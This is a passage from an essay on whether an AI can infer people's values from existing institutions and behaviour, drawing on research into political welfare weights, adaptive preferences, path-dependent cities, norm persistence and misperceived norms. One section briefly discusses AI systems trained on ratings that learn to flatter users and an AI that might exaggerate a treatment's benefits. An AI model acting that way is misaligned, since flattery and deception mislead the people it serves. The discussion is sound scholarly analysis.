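Jacobs and colleagues became more cautious about what the weights meant. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), an earlier version of their study, called them "social welfare weights" and left open whether the parties acted from ideology or strategy. The published version calls them "political weights" because they also reflect the parties' efforts to win votes and get into government. Middle-income voters are numerous, so every party has a reason to seek their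 votes. Dutch parties also have to govern in coalitions, which discourages them from moving far from the existing system. Groups that benefit from that system may also block changes to it.

Jacobs and colleagues also consider explanations that involve values. A party might tax low earners lightly because it thinks work gives people dignity, in which case the method would underestimate how much the party cares about the poor. Only some of the findings held when the researchers raised or lowered the elasticities by half. The weights still rose from the poor to the middle, but the negative weights for the rich disappeared with the lower elasticities. The study makes a good case that political influence shapes taxes, but it can't show how much of the pattern comes from influence and how much from conviction.

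*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) calculates similar weights from American tax returns but interprets them as costs. Each weight is what it costs the government to give one more dollar to people at a given income, including the effect of the tax change on behaviour. Hendren estimates that by making taxes less progressive, the government could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into about $1.50 to $2 for the rich. So a project that gives the poor $100 and costs the rich $120 is a bargain, because giving the poor the same amount through taxes would cost the rich $150 to $200. In an earlier draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2019), Hendren says the weights are useful even to someone who disagrees with the present tax schedule. This use of the status quo is sound because it treats the tax system as evidence of what can be done, not of what people value.

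In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010, hoping to replace a moral choice with a measurement. They conclude that the results either undermine the weights' moral relevance or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make about welfare. An AI that inferred a society's values from its institutions would face the same dilemma, usually with worse data and a less precise theory of how the institutions work.

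### Learning to want less

An AI could ignore the harbour, ask each resident of the town what they wanted, and count all the answers equally. This might correct for unequal power, but it would still underestimate the needs of people who had lowered their hopes. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by lowering their wants to fit limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with little, because the fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes and doesn't notice why he has stopped.

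The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. Gabriel relies on Sen for the point that people who have had little often learn to want little. A measure of welfare based on satisfied wants would then record less harm the more people had lowered their expectations.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes such a case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). For decades, Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala, India. Men at the kiln could move up to better-paid work, such as moulding bricks, but women could not. Jayamma knew this and didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were and would remain.

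An AI that had only a brick kiln's records would see a worker who came back every day and never asked for promotion. It might conclude that she was content to carry bricks, but the records would look the same if she wanted a better job and saw no point in asking, or if she had stopped thinking of it as something she might want. Asking her would help if she still wanted the job, but not if she had stopped considering it.

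Offering the women at the kiln moulding jobs would be a better test of whether they are content to carry bricks. If they applied as soon as they were allowed to, their earlier silence was not evidence of contentment. If none applied, the question would stay open, because they might prefer carrying bricks, or they might have lowered their hopes so long ago that a new rule wouldn't raise them right away.

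The best objection to this argument is that it is paternalistic. Everyone adapts to limits. A woman who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching hasn't made a mistake, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really enjoy her work. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that people too readily dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation. An observer who does this has already assumed that disability makes life worse, so they can't use the adaptation as evidence that it does. Discounting adapted wants may also take influence away from people who already have little. A market gives Jayamma's wants little weight because she is poor, but an AI that decided they weren't really her own might give them none.

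This objection is decisive against an AI that replaces people's stated wants with its own idea of what they should want, but much weaker against one that only doubts its evidence about what they want. The AI at the kiln can reasonably refuse to treat Jayamma's silence as proof that she is content, without claiming to know what she would prefer. It could tell her what the moulders earn and offer to help her apply for that work, and she could still say no.

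### The choice of a baseline

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that leaving things as they are takes sides. This matters for an AI that is unsure what people want, because it may leave things alone in order to stay neutral. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), Sunstein discusses a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Critics usually say the judges interfered too much with an elected legislature. Sunstein thinks the judges' deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, which made leaving it alone look neutral and changing it look partisan. But courts and legislatures had already shaped that distribution by making the property and contract law that determined who owned the bakery and which contracts the government would enforce.

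Sunstein contrasts this case with a 1937 decision in which the Court upheld a minimum wage for women. It described the absence of a minimum wage as, in effect, a subsidy to employers who paid too little for workers to live on. The two decisions disagreed about whether low wages were a neutral starting point or a public subsidy, and looking at the wages alone could not settle which view was right.

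The designers of the impact penalties described earlier also chose a baseline, but their aim was to keep a robot from breaking vases. A similar choice has larger effects when an AI helps to set wages. If the system at the kiln requires evidence before it recommends raising women's pay, but none before it recommends leaving their pay alone, it puts the whole burden of proof on the women. This would be true even if its designers had no opinion about women's wages and just used last year's payroll as the default.

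Defenders of the status quo can answer that every comparison needs a starting point, and that the existing one has a special claim because people have made plans around it. A family that took out a mortgage under one set of tax rules would suffer if those rules changed overnight. Sunstein's argument is compatible with this, because it shows only that keeping an existing distribution requires reasons, not that the distribution is unfair, and people's reliance on it may be one such reason. But reliance supports gradual change as well as no change, and it is a weak reason where the people who rely on an arrangement are mainly those who gain from it.

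### What an AI might follow instead

Gabriel brings these concerns into AI alignment. Revealed preferences are useful because an AI can observe them and use them to avoid doing things that nobody wants. But Gabriel warns that an AI that responded only to preferences might act on heavily compromised data that reflects "entrenched discrimination". For example, an AI trained on the kiln's records might learn to recommend men for moulding jobs and women for carrying, because everyone involved appeared to accept that arrangement.

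Gabriel considers whether an AI should follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would correct the preferences of a worker who didn't know what the moulders earned, but it wouldn't help if she knew and had stopped caring. It would also leave cruel preferences untouched, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. And the AI could no longer rely on observation alone, because somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences people show.

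An AI could also follow people's objective interests, such as health, shelter, education and a sense of self-worth. It would then count a worker's injured back as a harm whether or not she complained. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these basic interests than about what it is rational to want. But what benefits one person may wrong another, as when someone gains by stealing. Gabriel concludes that alignment needs moral principles, and that the main task is to find fair ones that people with different beliefs could endorse, not to discover the true morality and program it into machines.

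Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want fixed standards instead. They argue that even sincere and widely shared preferences often keep societies poor, corrupt or unhappy. They also distrust negotiated standards, since the negotiators may hold the same bad values. They would train AI to pursue competence, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. AI could still adapt to local languages and customs, and to reasonable disagreements such as whether to favor economic growth or conservation.

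Kazeev and Phan object to preferences mainly because people say they want accurate and honest answers but tend to reward agreement and confidence when they rate an AI's replies. A system trained on those ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds, rather than by whether the user liked reading the plan. This is a good argument against using people's immediate reactions to measure what they value, since people say they want something else.

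Kazeev and Phan's evidence about whole societies is more mixed. They cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. They list this under values that majorities hold, but people can report that a practice is common and still hate it. The AI that read the birthday envelope as enthusiasm made the same mistake. They also report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable, which is better evidence of attitudes. They describe such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, so they agree with Sen that people's circumstances can shape what they accept.

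Kazeev and Phan also see a danger of paternalism in their own proposal. An AI that cared only about results might lie to get them, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They rule this out by making honesty a limit on what the AI may do, so that no benefit to the patient can justify a lie. The AI may still choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor would.

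This protects people from being deceived for their own good, but it does little about adaptive preferences, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success. If Jayamma asked how to carry more bricks with less pain, a competent and honest AI would help her do that. It would tell her the truth about the moulders' pay if she asked, but someone who has stopped imagining a better job may never ask. An AI that raised the matter unprompted would be acting on a further view about what is good for her, which would have to be justified separately.

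Critics also charge that the standards come from a particular Western tradition and are less universal than they look. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the standards comes from within a tradition, but reply that what matters is whether something outside people's preferences can settle whether an AI has met them. The accuracy of an answer can be tested against the facts, the competence of advice against its results, and an AI's honesty against its own estimates. Kazeev and Phan argue that no such test exists for the proper role of women, so an AI that took a position on it could only copy what people happen to think.

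The reply works well for accuracy. A vaccine is as effective in a village that distrusts it as in one that welcomes it. But an external test for accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy should matter compared with, say, kindness or family loyalty. People from different traditions may agree that a blunt answer is accurate but disagree about whether a dying man should hear it.

Lawfulness is the hardest standard to defend in this way. Kazeev and Phan measure it by whether officials apply rules predictably and equally, not by whether the rules are just. They note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, and a government could enforce such a law consistently. They answer that their standard mainly bars an AI from helping with things like bribery and faked evidence, and doesn't require it to carry out every lawful request.

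But fixed standards of accuracy, honesty, lawfulness and competence give an AI no reason to refuse to help with a practice that is harmful and legal. Kazeev and Phan object to AI systems that endorse hitting children. They report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI could give a parent accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to hit a child, and the advice would count as competent if the parent's goal was obedience. To refuse, the AI would need a principle about what parents owe their children, which is the kind of moral judgement Kazeev and Phan hoped their fixed standards would make unnecessary.

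## Do arrangements outlast the reasons for them?

Richmond, Virginia, grew up beside rapids that stopped ocean ships from sailing farther up the James River. Inland tobacco growers sent their crops downriver to sell there. Merchants settled nearby, and banks followed. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but the city remained. An AI that took Richmond's location as evidence of what its residents want might conclude that they care about the rapids.

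Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that choices people make because of temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. This influence of past events on present arrangements is called path dependence. Cities are a good place to look for it because historians can often date when the reason for a city's location arose and when that reason disappeared.

### Cities beside obsolete rapids

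In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied many places like Richmond. A portage is a spot where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland around an obstacle. In the south-eastern United States, many portages lie on the fall line, where rivers run over their last rapids before the sea. The land changes only gradually there, so a portage site is much like other places along the same river, except that it once gave traders a reason to stop.

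That reason had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century. In 1880, the average fall-line county had 13.1% of all the water-transport jobs along its river. By 1930 it had 2.6%. But in 2000, across 53 river basins, places within 15 miles of an old portage were still much more densely populated than comparable places. Bleakley and Lin put the difference at 50% to 110%, depending on the measure, but those figures are differences in logarithms, which understate the gap. After exact conversion, they show that the portage sites were about 1.7 times as bright at night and had about three times the population density.

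Cities at the old portage sites are still larger where there was once more trade. A river that drained more land above the rapids brought more goods down to them, and a portage site with 10% more land upstream is about 4% denser today. Augusta, Georgia, has a large area upstream and became a substantial city. Louisville, Georgia, on the next river to the south-west, has a small area upstream and is now roughly a tenth of Augusta's size, though it was briefly the state capital around 1800.

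Bleakley and Lin found no slow decline in the portage cities, so the cities' survival can't be explained just by people taking a long time to leave. The cities reached their present size relative to other places in the early twentieth century, after the portages had become obsolete. Leftover buildings don't explain their survival either, since a smaller share of the housing is old at portage sites than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin can't rule out some other large investment they overlooked, but they think the most likely explanation is coordination. People want to live near other people and may not much mind where, so they live where the portages first drew a population.

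Richmond's population is therefore good evidence that people want to be near jobs and neighbours, but very weak evidence that they prefer that stretch of river to another. Wrongly inferring that preference would do little harm here, because a city a few miles away would probably have served its residents just as well.

### Towns that stayed in the wrong place

Michaels and Rauch (2018), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, looked for cases in which staying put was a disadvantage. The Romans built similar towns in what are now France and Britain, many of them along the roads their army used. After the last legions left Britain around 410, urban life there collapsed, and from about 450 to 600 the towns no longer functioned. Many French towns shrank but survived. In the Middle Ages, better water transport made access to the sea more valuable. The British could take this into account when choosing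 sites because they were founding towns afresh, while the French mostly had towns already.

Michaels and Rauch divided the land into squares one kilometre wide and calculated how many times more likely squares near a Roman town were to contain a later town than squares elsewhere. In the study's 2013 working paper, they report that from about 700 to 1700 this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today, 16 of France's 20 largest cities are near the site of a Roman town, compared with three of Britain's 20 largest. Towns in the two countries were about equally persistent both before the Roman collapse and after the Middle Ages, so the difference was not simply due to the British being more willing to move.

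Medieval towns in Britain were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have access to the coast, directly or by a navigable river. In France the proportion hardly changed. As late as 1700, 42% of French townspeople lived without good access to the coast, compared with 13% in Britain. Michaels and Rauch argue that this mattered because towns with access grew faster after 1200 and people in both countries spent heavily on digging canals. Faster growth doesn't prove that the residents were better off, but the canals are strong evidence that people wanted the access their towns lacked.

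On this account, the French stayed because living in an existing town was worth more to each resident than moving to a better site where nobody lived. Bishops may also have kept some towns going through the worst centuries. French towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive to the present than those without one, which survived at about the British rate. The location of such a town may be better evidence of where a bishop lived 1,600 years ago than of where anyone would choose to build now.

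The people of Dijon have excellent reasons to want the city where it is, even though it stands on a river that boats could not use. Their homes, relatives and jobs are there. These reasons developed around the city after the Romans had gone. Discovering that the city was in the wrong place for medieval trade would not justify an AI in moving it.

### Why bombed cities came back

Research on Japan seems to point the other way. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the population homeless. If accidents of history determined where cities grew, destruction on this scale should have permanently changed the pattern.

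Davis and Weinstein compared 303 Japanese cities, about 80% of which had escaped the wartime bombing almost untouched, and found that those that lost the most people in the war grew fastest afterwards. After allowing for growth before the war, they estimate that the bombed cities had regained about three quarters of the lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government money for rebuilding made little difference. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends, although so many residents had died that returning refugees could not account for the recovery.

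Davis and Weinstein think people came back mainly because the sites had lasting advantages, such as rivers, plains and access to the sea. Japan's regions also ranked in much the same order by population density in 1998 as in 725, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. If Davis and Weinstein are right, the location of Japanese cities reflects reasons that still hold, and an AI could learn something from it about what people need.

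But people would also have come back if each of them expected the others to. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, looked for evidence of this inside Hiroshima. The atomic bomb destroyed nearly everything within 2 kilometres of the city centre and spared much of the outskirts. Survivors could have built a new centre farther out, but within five years the old centre was again the busiest part of the city. Altitude, access to water and the other site characteristics that Takeda and Yamagishi could measure did not explain the recovery.

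They then built a mathematical model of how people choose where to live and work. It reproduced the recovery only if people gained a lot from being near one another. It also had a second solution, in which the centre never recovered because nobody expected it to. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that official plans, property rights, the tram network and popular stories about rebuilding may have led people to expect a return to the old centre. They estimated the model from data for 1955 to 1975, after the recovery, so it shows only that expectations could have been decisive.

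This explanation also fits the French and British towns. After a war of a few years, people still remember where the centre was and expect others to go back there. In Britain, towns were out of use for about 150 years, long enough to erase both property rights and the expectation of return. So an arrangement can survive a catastrophe without having any lasting advantage. Effort is usually a sign that people want the result, and the people who worked extremely hard to rebuild central Hiroshima did want it, but perhaps only because they thought everyone else was coming back too.

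### A keyboard for typewriters that jammed

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, though researchers still disagree about what it shows. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes developed around 1870. Each key swung a metal bar against the paper, and neighbouring bars jammed if they moved in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys until the bars jammed less often. By the 1890s, other typewriters were free of this problem, and some had a layout with ten very useful letters in one row.

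Those machines came too late, according to David. Typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY in the late 1880s. Offices bought the machines that typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. A manufacturer could change its keyboards cheaply, while a typist would have to relearn a skill, so the rival manufacturers offered QWERTY. A very small lead may have decided the matter, since the country had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

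David concludes that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists switched to the rival Dvorak layout and their extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between layouts. They found virtually no evidence that Dvorak is better and judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative.

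Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute that QWERTY was an accident. They cite a count of how often consecutive letters in a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words had neighboring type bars. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore a very good solution to jamming, and they think economists should stop using it as the model case of an inferior standard.

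Their evidence makes QWERTY a better example of an arrangement that has outlasted its reason. Sholes had a good reason for the layout, but modern keyboards have no bars that can jam. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the separate question of whether another layout would now be better. A typist today can change a computer's layout in its settings without waiting for anyone else. If the gain made up for the retraining within ten days of work, many more professional typists would probably have switched. Hardly any have, which suggests that the gain is small, or at least that typists don't believe in it.

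### How a bad norm lasts

One typist can learn a new layout alone, but it is much harder to abandon a social norm alone. Suppose the families on a street give each other expensive presents every December, and all of them would be happier with small ones. Whenever two families exchange presents, each gets the following number of points:

| Your family gives | The other gives an expensive present | The other gives a small present |
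|---|---|---|
| An expensive present | 3 | 2 |
| A small present | 0 | 4 |

Each family gets 3 if both keep the old norm and 4 if both adopt the new one. If they choose differently, the family that spent more is a little annoyed and gets 2, while the family that spent less is mortified and gets 0.

Let p be the share of the other families that have switched to small presents. The average scores are then:

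Expensive presents: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Small presents: 0(1 − p) + 4p = 4p

A family gains by switching to small presents only if 4p is greater than 3 − p, where p is the share of families on the street that have switched, so p must be above 0.6. A family that switches alone drops from 3 points to 0. Even when half the street has switched, a family that gives expensive presents averages 2.5 points and one that gives small presents averages 2, so the rest have no reason to switch.

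In this game, all the families could know that everyone prefers small presents and still go on buying expensive ones. The old norm is an inefficient equilibrium, and *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes the same problem in technologies. Researchers have used similar games to explain much more harmful customs, including footbinding and genital cutting.

The better the new norm is, the smaller the share of families that must switch. If small presents were worth 6 points to each family instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 60% to about 43%. At 40 points it would be about 7%. In all three cases, a family that switched alone would get 0, so an observer on a street where nobody had switched would see the same expensive presents.

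### Punishing people who break the rule

In this game, embarrassment is part of the mismatch. People also punish rule-breakers on purpose, and this can keep almost any rule in place. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed why in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). A group may punish those who fail to punish as well as those who break the rule, which gives people a reason not to leave punishment to others, even though punishing someone takes time and makes enemies.

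In a made-up example, every household in a village of 21 must repaint its front door each month. A household loses 5 points by repainting. If it skips the job, each of its 20 neighbours snubs it, and with each snub the household loses 1 point and the neighbour loses half a point.

1. A household that doesn't paint saves 5 points and loses 20, so it paints.
2. A household that won't join in a snub saves half a point, but the others treat this as an offence too, so it loses about 20.
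3. Since everyone paints, there is hardly ever anyone to snub, and keeping the rule going costs the neighbours almost nothing.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether painted doors do the village any good. The result would be the same if the monthly chore were cleaning the well or burning a sack of grain, as long as the chore meant losing fewer than 20 points. An AI that visited the village would see freshly painted doors and probably no snubbing, because villagers rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

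The result explains how a rule persists but not how it begins. If only three households were willing to punish, a household that skipped the job would lose 3 points and save 5, so the rule would collapse. Villages with and without painted doors can both be stable, so which rule a village has may depend on something that happened long ago. This seriously weakens the argument that a custom's survival shows its worth. Competition between villages might eventually favour those with useful rules, but within a village punishment protects useful and useless rules equally well.

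In *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested whether real people would enforce a harmful rule. In the usual version of their game, players put money into a common pot, and each contribution benefits the group. The researchers changed the returns so that every contribution left both the contributor and the group worse off. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and the group lost more money.

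In a second experiment, most participants considered it socially inappropriate to contribute nothing, even though that was best for everyone. Plausibly, they had learned outside the laboratory that decent people chip in, and carried the rule into a game where the reason for it no longer applied. If so, the experiment shows the same pattern as the French towns, over a much shorter time. It also suggests that people can sincerely approve of a rule that works against them, so we can't assume that everyone secretly opposes such a rule just because people punish those who break it.

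### Which norm lasts when people make mistakes

*The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by the economist H. Peyton Young, models what happens over a very long time when people sometimes break a norm by accident or just to see what happens. In the model, people repeatedly play a coordination game with different partners. Each player looks at a sample of what others have done recently and usually chooses the best response to it, but occasionally does something else. Most of these deviations have no lasting effect, but once in a while enough of them coincide to tip the whole group into another convention.

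Young proved that if mistakes are rare, the group will spend almost all of its time in whichever convention is hardest for mistakes to overturn. In a game with two options, this need not be the one people like best. In the gift-giving game, the old norm is worse but harder to end, because more than 60% of families would have to give small presents by mistake to end it, while mistakes by a little over 40% would end the new one.

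A simplified version of the model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 11 families each look at what the whole street did last December and choose the better response, but make a mistake one time in ten. At least seven families must make a mistake in the same year for the street to switch from expensive presents to small ones, while five are enough for it to switch back.

P(at least 7 mistakes out of 11) ≈ 0.000023, or about 1 in 44,000

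P(at least 5 mistakes out of 11) ≈ 0.0028, or about 1 in 360

Families on the street would therefore give expensive presents over 99% of the time, though every family prefers small ones. The small-present norm would be sturdier only if it were worth more than 5 points to each family. So if a norm has lasted through many disturbances, that is some evidence that no alternative is vastly better. With these numbers, though, families could be getting 3 points when they could have had nearly 5.

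Young's result describes the very long run, which may be too long to matter. If the families made a mistake only one time in a hundred, a street that had adopted small presents would keep them for about 23 million years on average. On any human timescale, the norm would then depend on where the street started. Larger groups take longer to switch norms by accident, unless people respond mainly to a few neighbours. Real norms often change much faster than this, because people usually break them on purpose.

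### How many people it takes to change a norm

In *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) explain that change usually begins with a few committed people who care more about the new norm than about disapproval. Others see them break the old norm and revise their expectations. At the tipping point, even cautious people are better off following the new norm. In computer simulations, the share of committed people needed to overturn a convention has ranged from 3% to 40%, so researchers turned to experiments.

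In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues had people meet in pairs online and try to agree on a name for an unfamiliar object. Once the group had settled on one name, the researchers introduced a minority who insisted on another. Andrighetto and Vriens report that the minority always changed the group's choice when it made up at least 25% of the group, and never did when it was smaller.

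The 25% threshold from the experiment should not be taken as a general law. No name was better than another, and nobody risked losing friends over the choice. The committed members were also there to push the new name regardless of the consequences for themselves, whereas a family that starts giving small presents has to bear the embarrassment itself. In the gift-giving game, the threshold is 60%.

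In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) came closer to testing whether arrangements keep up with what people want. Players chose between blue and green and earned points for matching. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The researchers then gradually changed the rewards so that more and more players would have earned more if the group switched to green. They predicted beforehand that a group would tip at 35%, and for 23 of 24 groups their model correctly predicted whether the norm would change.

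In many groups, blue survived after people stopped wanting it. This happened even when the players set the penalty for a mismatch themselves, because they set it too high. Groups were much more likely to abandon the old norm when something helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. Because the researchers set the rewards, they know exactly what each player wanted, so this is unusually direct evidence that a norm can outlast people's reasons for following it. But the groups were small and the norm was only minutes old.

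A new norm can be misleading too. Andrighetto and Vriens point out that after a tipping point, most people change their behaviour because their expectations have changed, not their own beliefs. In the naming experiment, a quarter of the group was enough to change what everyone did. An observer who arrived afterwards and assumed everyone had wanted the new name would overestimate its original support by a factor of four.

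Groups of AI systems behave similarly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game with one another. The models settled on shared names, which committed minorities could overturn. Groups also developed strong biases towards particular names even when the individual models showed none. A group's behaviour may therefore show a preference that none of its members has.

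Norms can also follow changing conditions fairly closely. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys that tracked social distancing from June 2021 to February 2022, as the risk from COVID-19 fell and then rose again. The norm partly followed the risk, but with a delay. The paper also describes theoretical work by Efferson and colleagues on conformity. The wish to conform keeps a harmful norm in place, but it can speed up the norm's end once enough people have changed. That is why a norm may seem fixed for generations and then disappear quickly. In early 2020, for example, people suddenly stopped shaking hands, which was an age-old custom.

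### What weakens an arrangement as evidence

How old an arrangement is matters much less than how easily people could have dropped it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people set something up because they want it, and that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that they stop wanting it for good. If it is easy to change, they then have a 1 in 2 chance of getting rid of it each year. If it is hard to change, the chance is 1 in 1,000. When an observer finds the arrangement still in place, the probability that people still want it is:

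| Arrangement | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to change | 98% | 98% |
| Hard to change | 90% | 38% |

An old arrangement that is easy to change is as good evidence of what people want now as a new one. If a family has kept its spoons in the same drawer for 40 years, the drawer probably still suits them, because anyone could have moved the spoons at any time. Age weakens the evidence only where people who stop wanting something are likely to be stuck with it. An AI should ask what one person would lose by abandoning the arrangement. Someone who moved the spoons would lose nothing, a typist who switched keyboard layouts would need some weeks of practice, and a family that stopped giving small presents would lose the goodwill of everyone on their street.

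Changed conditions can matter more than an arrangement's age or the difficulty of switching. The 38% in the table applies to an observer who doesn't know whether the original reason still holds. Someone who knows that the boats stopped coming to Richmond a century ago can rule out the portage as a reason for living there now. An AI with access to historical records could often rule out the original reasons for other arrangements in the same way. It would still have to check whether people had since acquired new reasons, as the residents of Dijon have.

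Punishment weakens the evidence by making it harder to leave and by discouraging people from saying that they want to. It can also survive a change that would end an ordinary convention. If a cheap device let typists learn a new layout overnight, one typist could switch without trouble. No such device would help the household that wants to stop painting its door, because the neighbours would still snub it.

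The best evidence comes from times when people had to choose afresh. The map of medieval Britain would be a better guide to what townspeople needed than the map of medieval France, because the British had lost their old towns and built many of the new ones near navigable water. An AI could learn in the same way, on a smaller scale, from a family that has just moved house or a firm in its first month. But people often copy what they did before or what their new neighbours do, so a family that moves to a street where people give expensive presents will probably start giving them too.

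## Does following a norm show that people endorse it?

In the gift-giving game, families keep buying expensive presents even if they all know that everyone would prefer small ones. Real neighbours may not know this, because nobody wants to look stingy by raising the subject. Each family sees the others spending freely and concludes that it is the only one that would prefer small presents.

People can follow a norm they privately reject because they mistakenly think others support it. Social psychologists have studied this phenomenon, called pluralistic ignorance, since the 1930s. It keeps a norm going because each person's obedience looks like support to everyone else. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) collects several examples. College students joined in binge drinking that many of them disliked because they thought their classmates were committed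 to it. White Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict racial segregation. Some parents hit their children for fear of seeming weak, in communities where most parents privately disagree with hitting.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because the real ones would be unacceptable. An employee who praises the birthday envelope while wishing it would disappear is falsifying a preference. If enough employees do this, their colleagues will overestimate support for the custom, so preference falsification often produces pluralistic ignorance. But it can also sustain a norm when everyone knows what the others really think. The citizens of a dictatorship may all know that the applause is fake and still clap, because the police are watching. Publishing an honest opinion poll might end the birthday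 custom by correcting the employees' beliefs, but it wouldn't remove the citizens' reason to clap.

### What Saudi husbands believed about their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what happens when people learn what others really think. In a national survey of young married Saudi men in early 2018, only 4% said their wives worked outside the home. Husbands there commonly have the final say on whether their wives do so, so an AI that knew only these facts would probably infer that Saudi men opposed women working outside the home.

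For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, all with at least some college education. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others in his group had agreed, and the best guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

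The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man had to choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who weren't shown the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, 34% of whom chose the service if they saw the figure and 21% if they didn't. The rate for the others hardly changed, though the experiment was too small to establish that the two groups responded differently.

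Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and used the answers of 381 of them:

| What the husband reported | Saw no figures | Saw the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences probably are not.

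In another experiment, a survey company let about 300 women choose for themselves between a day's work phoning people from home and a day interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random set of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18% chose the malls and 15% turned up there. Being told raised the first share by 15 percentage points and the second by 11.

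The men's average guess of 63% means they typically thought most of the others agreed with them, so the case doesn't quite fit psychologists' definition of pluralistic ignorance, though Bursztyn and colleagues use the term. Disapproval from a minority can still deter a man if he thinks the minority is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a couple would gain 3 points if the wife took a job outside the home, and would lose 1 point for every 10% of the neighbours who disapproved. If the husband thinks 37% disapprove, he expects to lose 3.7 points and says no, but if he learns that only 13% do, he expects to lose 1.3 and says yes.

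The men might have told the researchers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear. To check, the researchers gave some of the men in the national survey a list of political positions and asked only how many they supported. Half of these men got a list that included a position in favor of women working, and half got the same list without it. If the average count were 2.0 without that position and 2.8 with it, 80% of the men would support it, though none would have revealed his own view. The actual estimate from this method was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

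So a false belief about their neighbours was holding some couples back. That belief doesn't explain most of the gap between what the men approved of and what their wives did, since two thirds of the men who learned the truth still took the gift card. A man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to work.

### Other countries and other questions

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, extended the question to more than 66,000 respondents in 60 countries. In every country, a majority agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated how many others agreed. Average support was 91%, while people guessed about 71%. They underestimated men's support by 29 percentage points and women's by 13.

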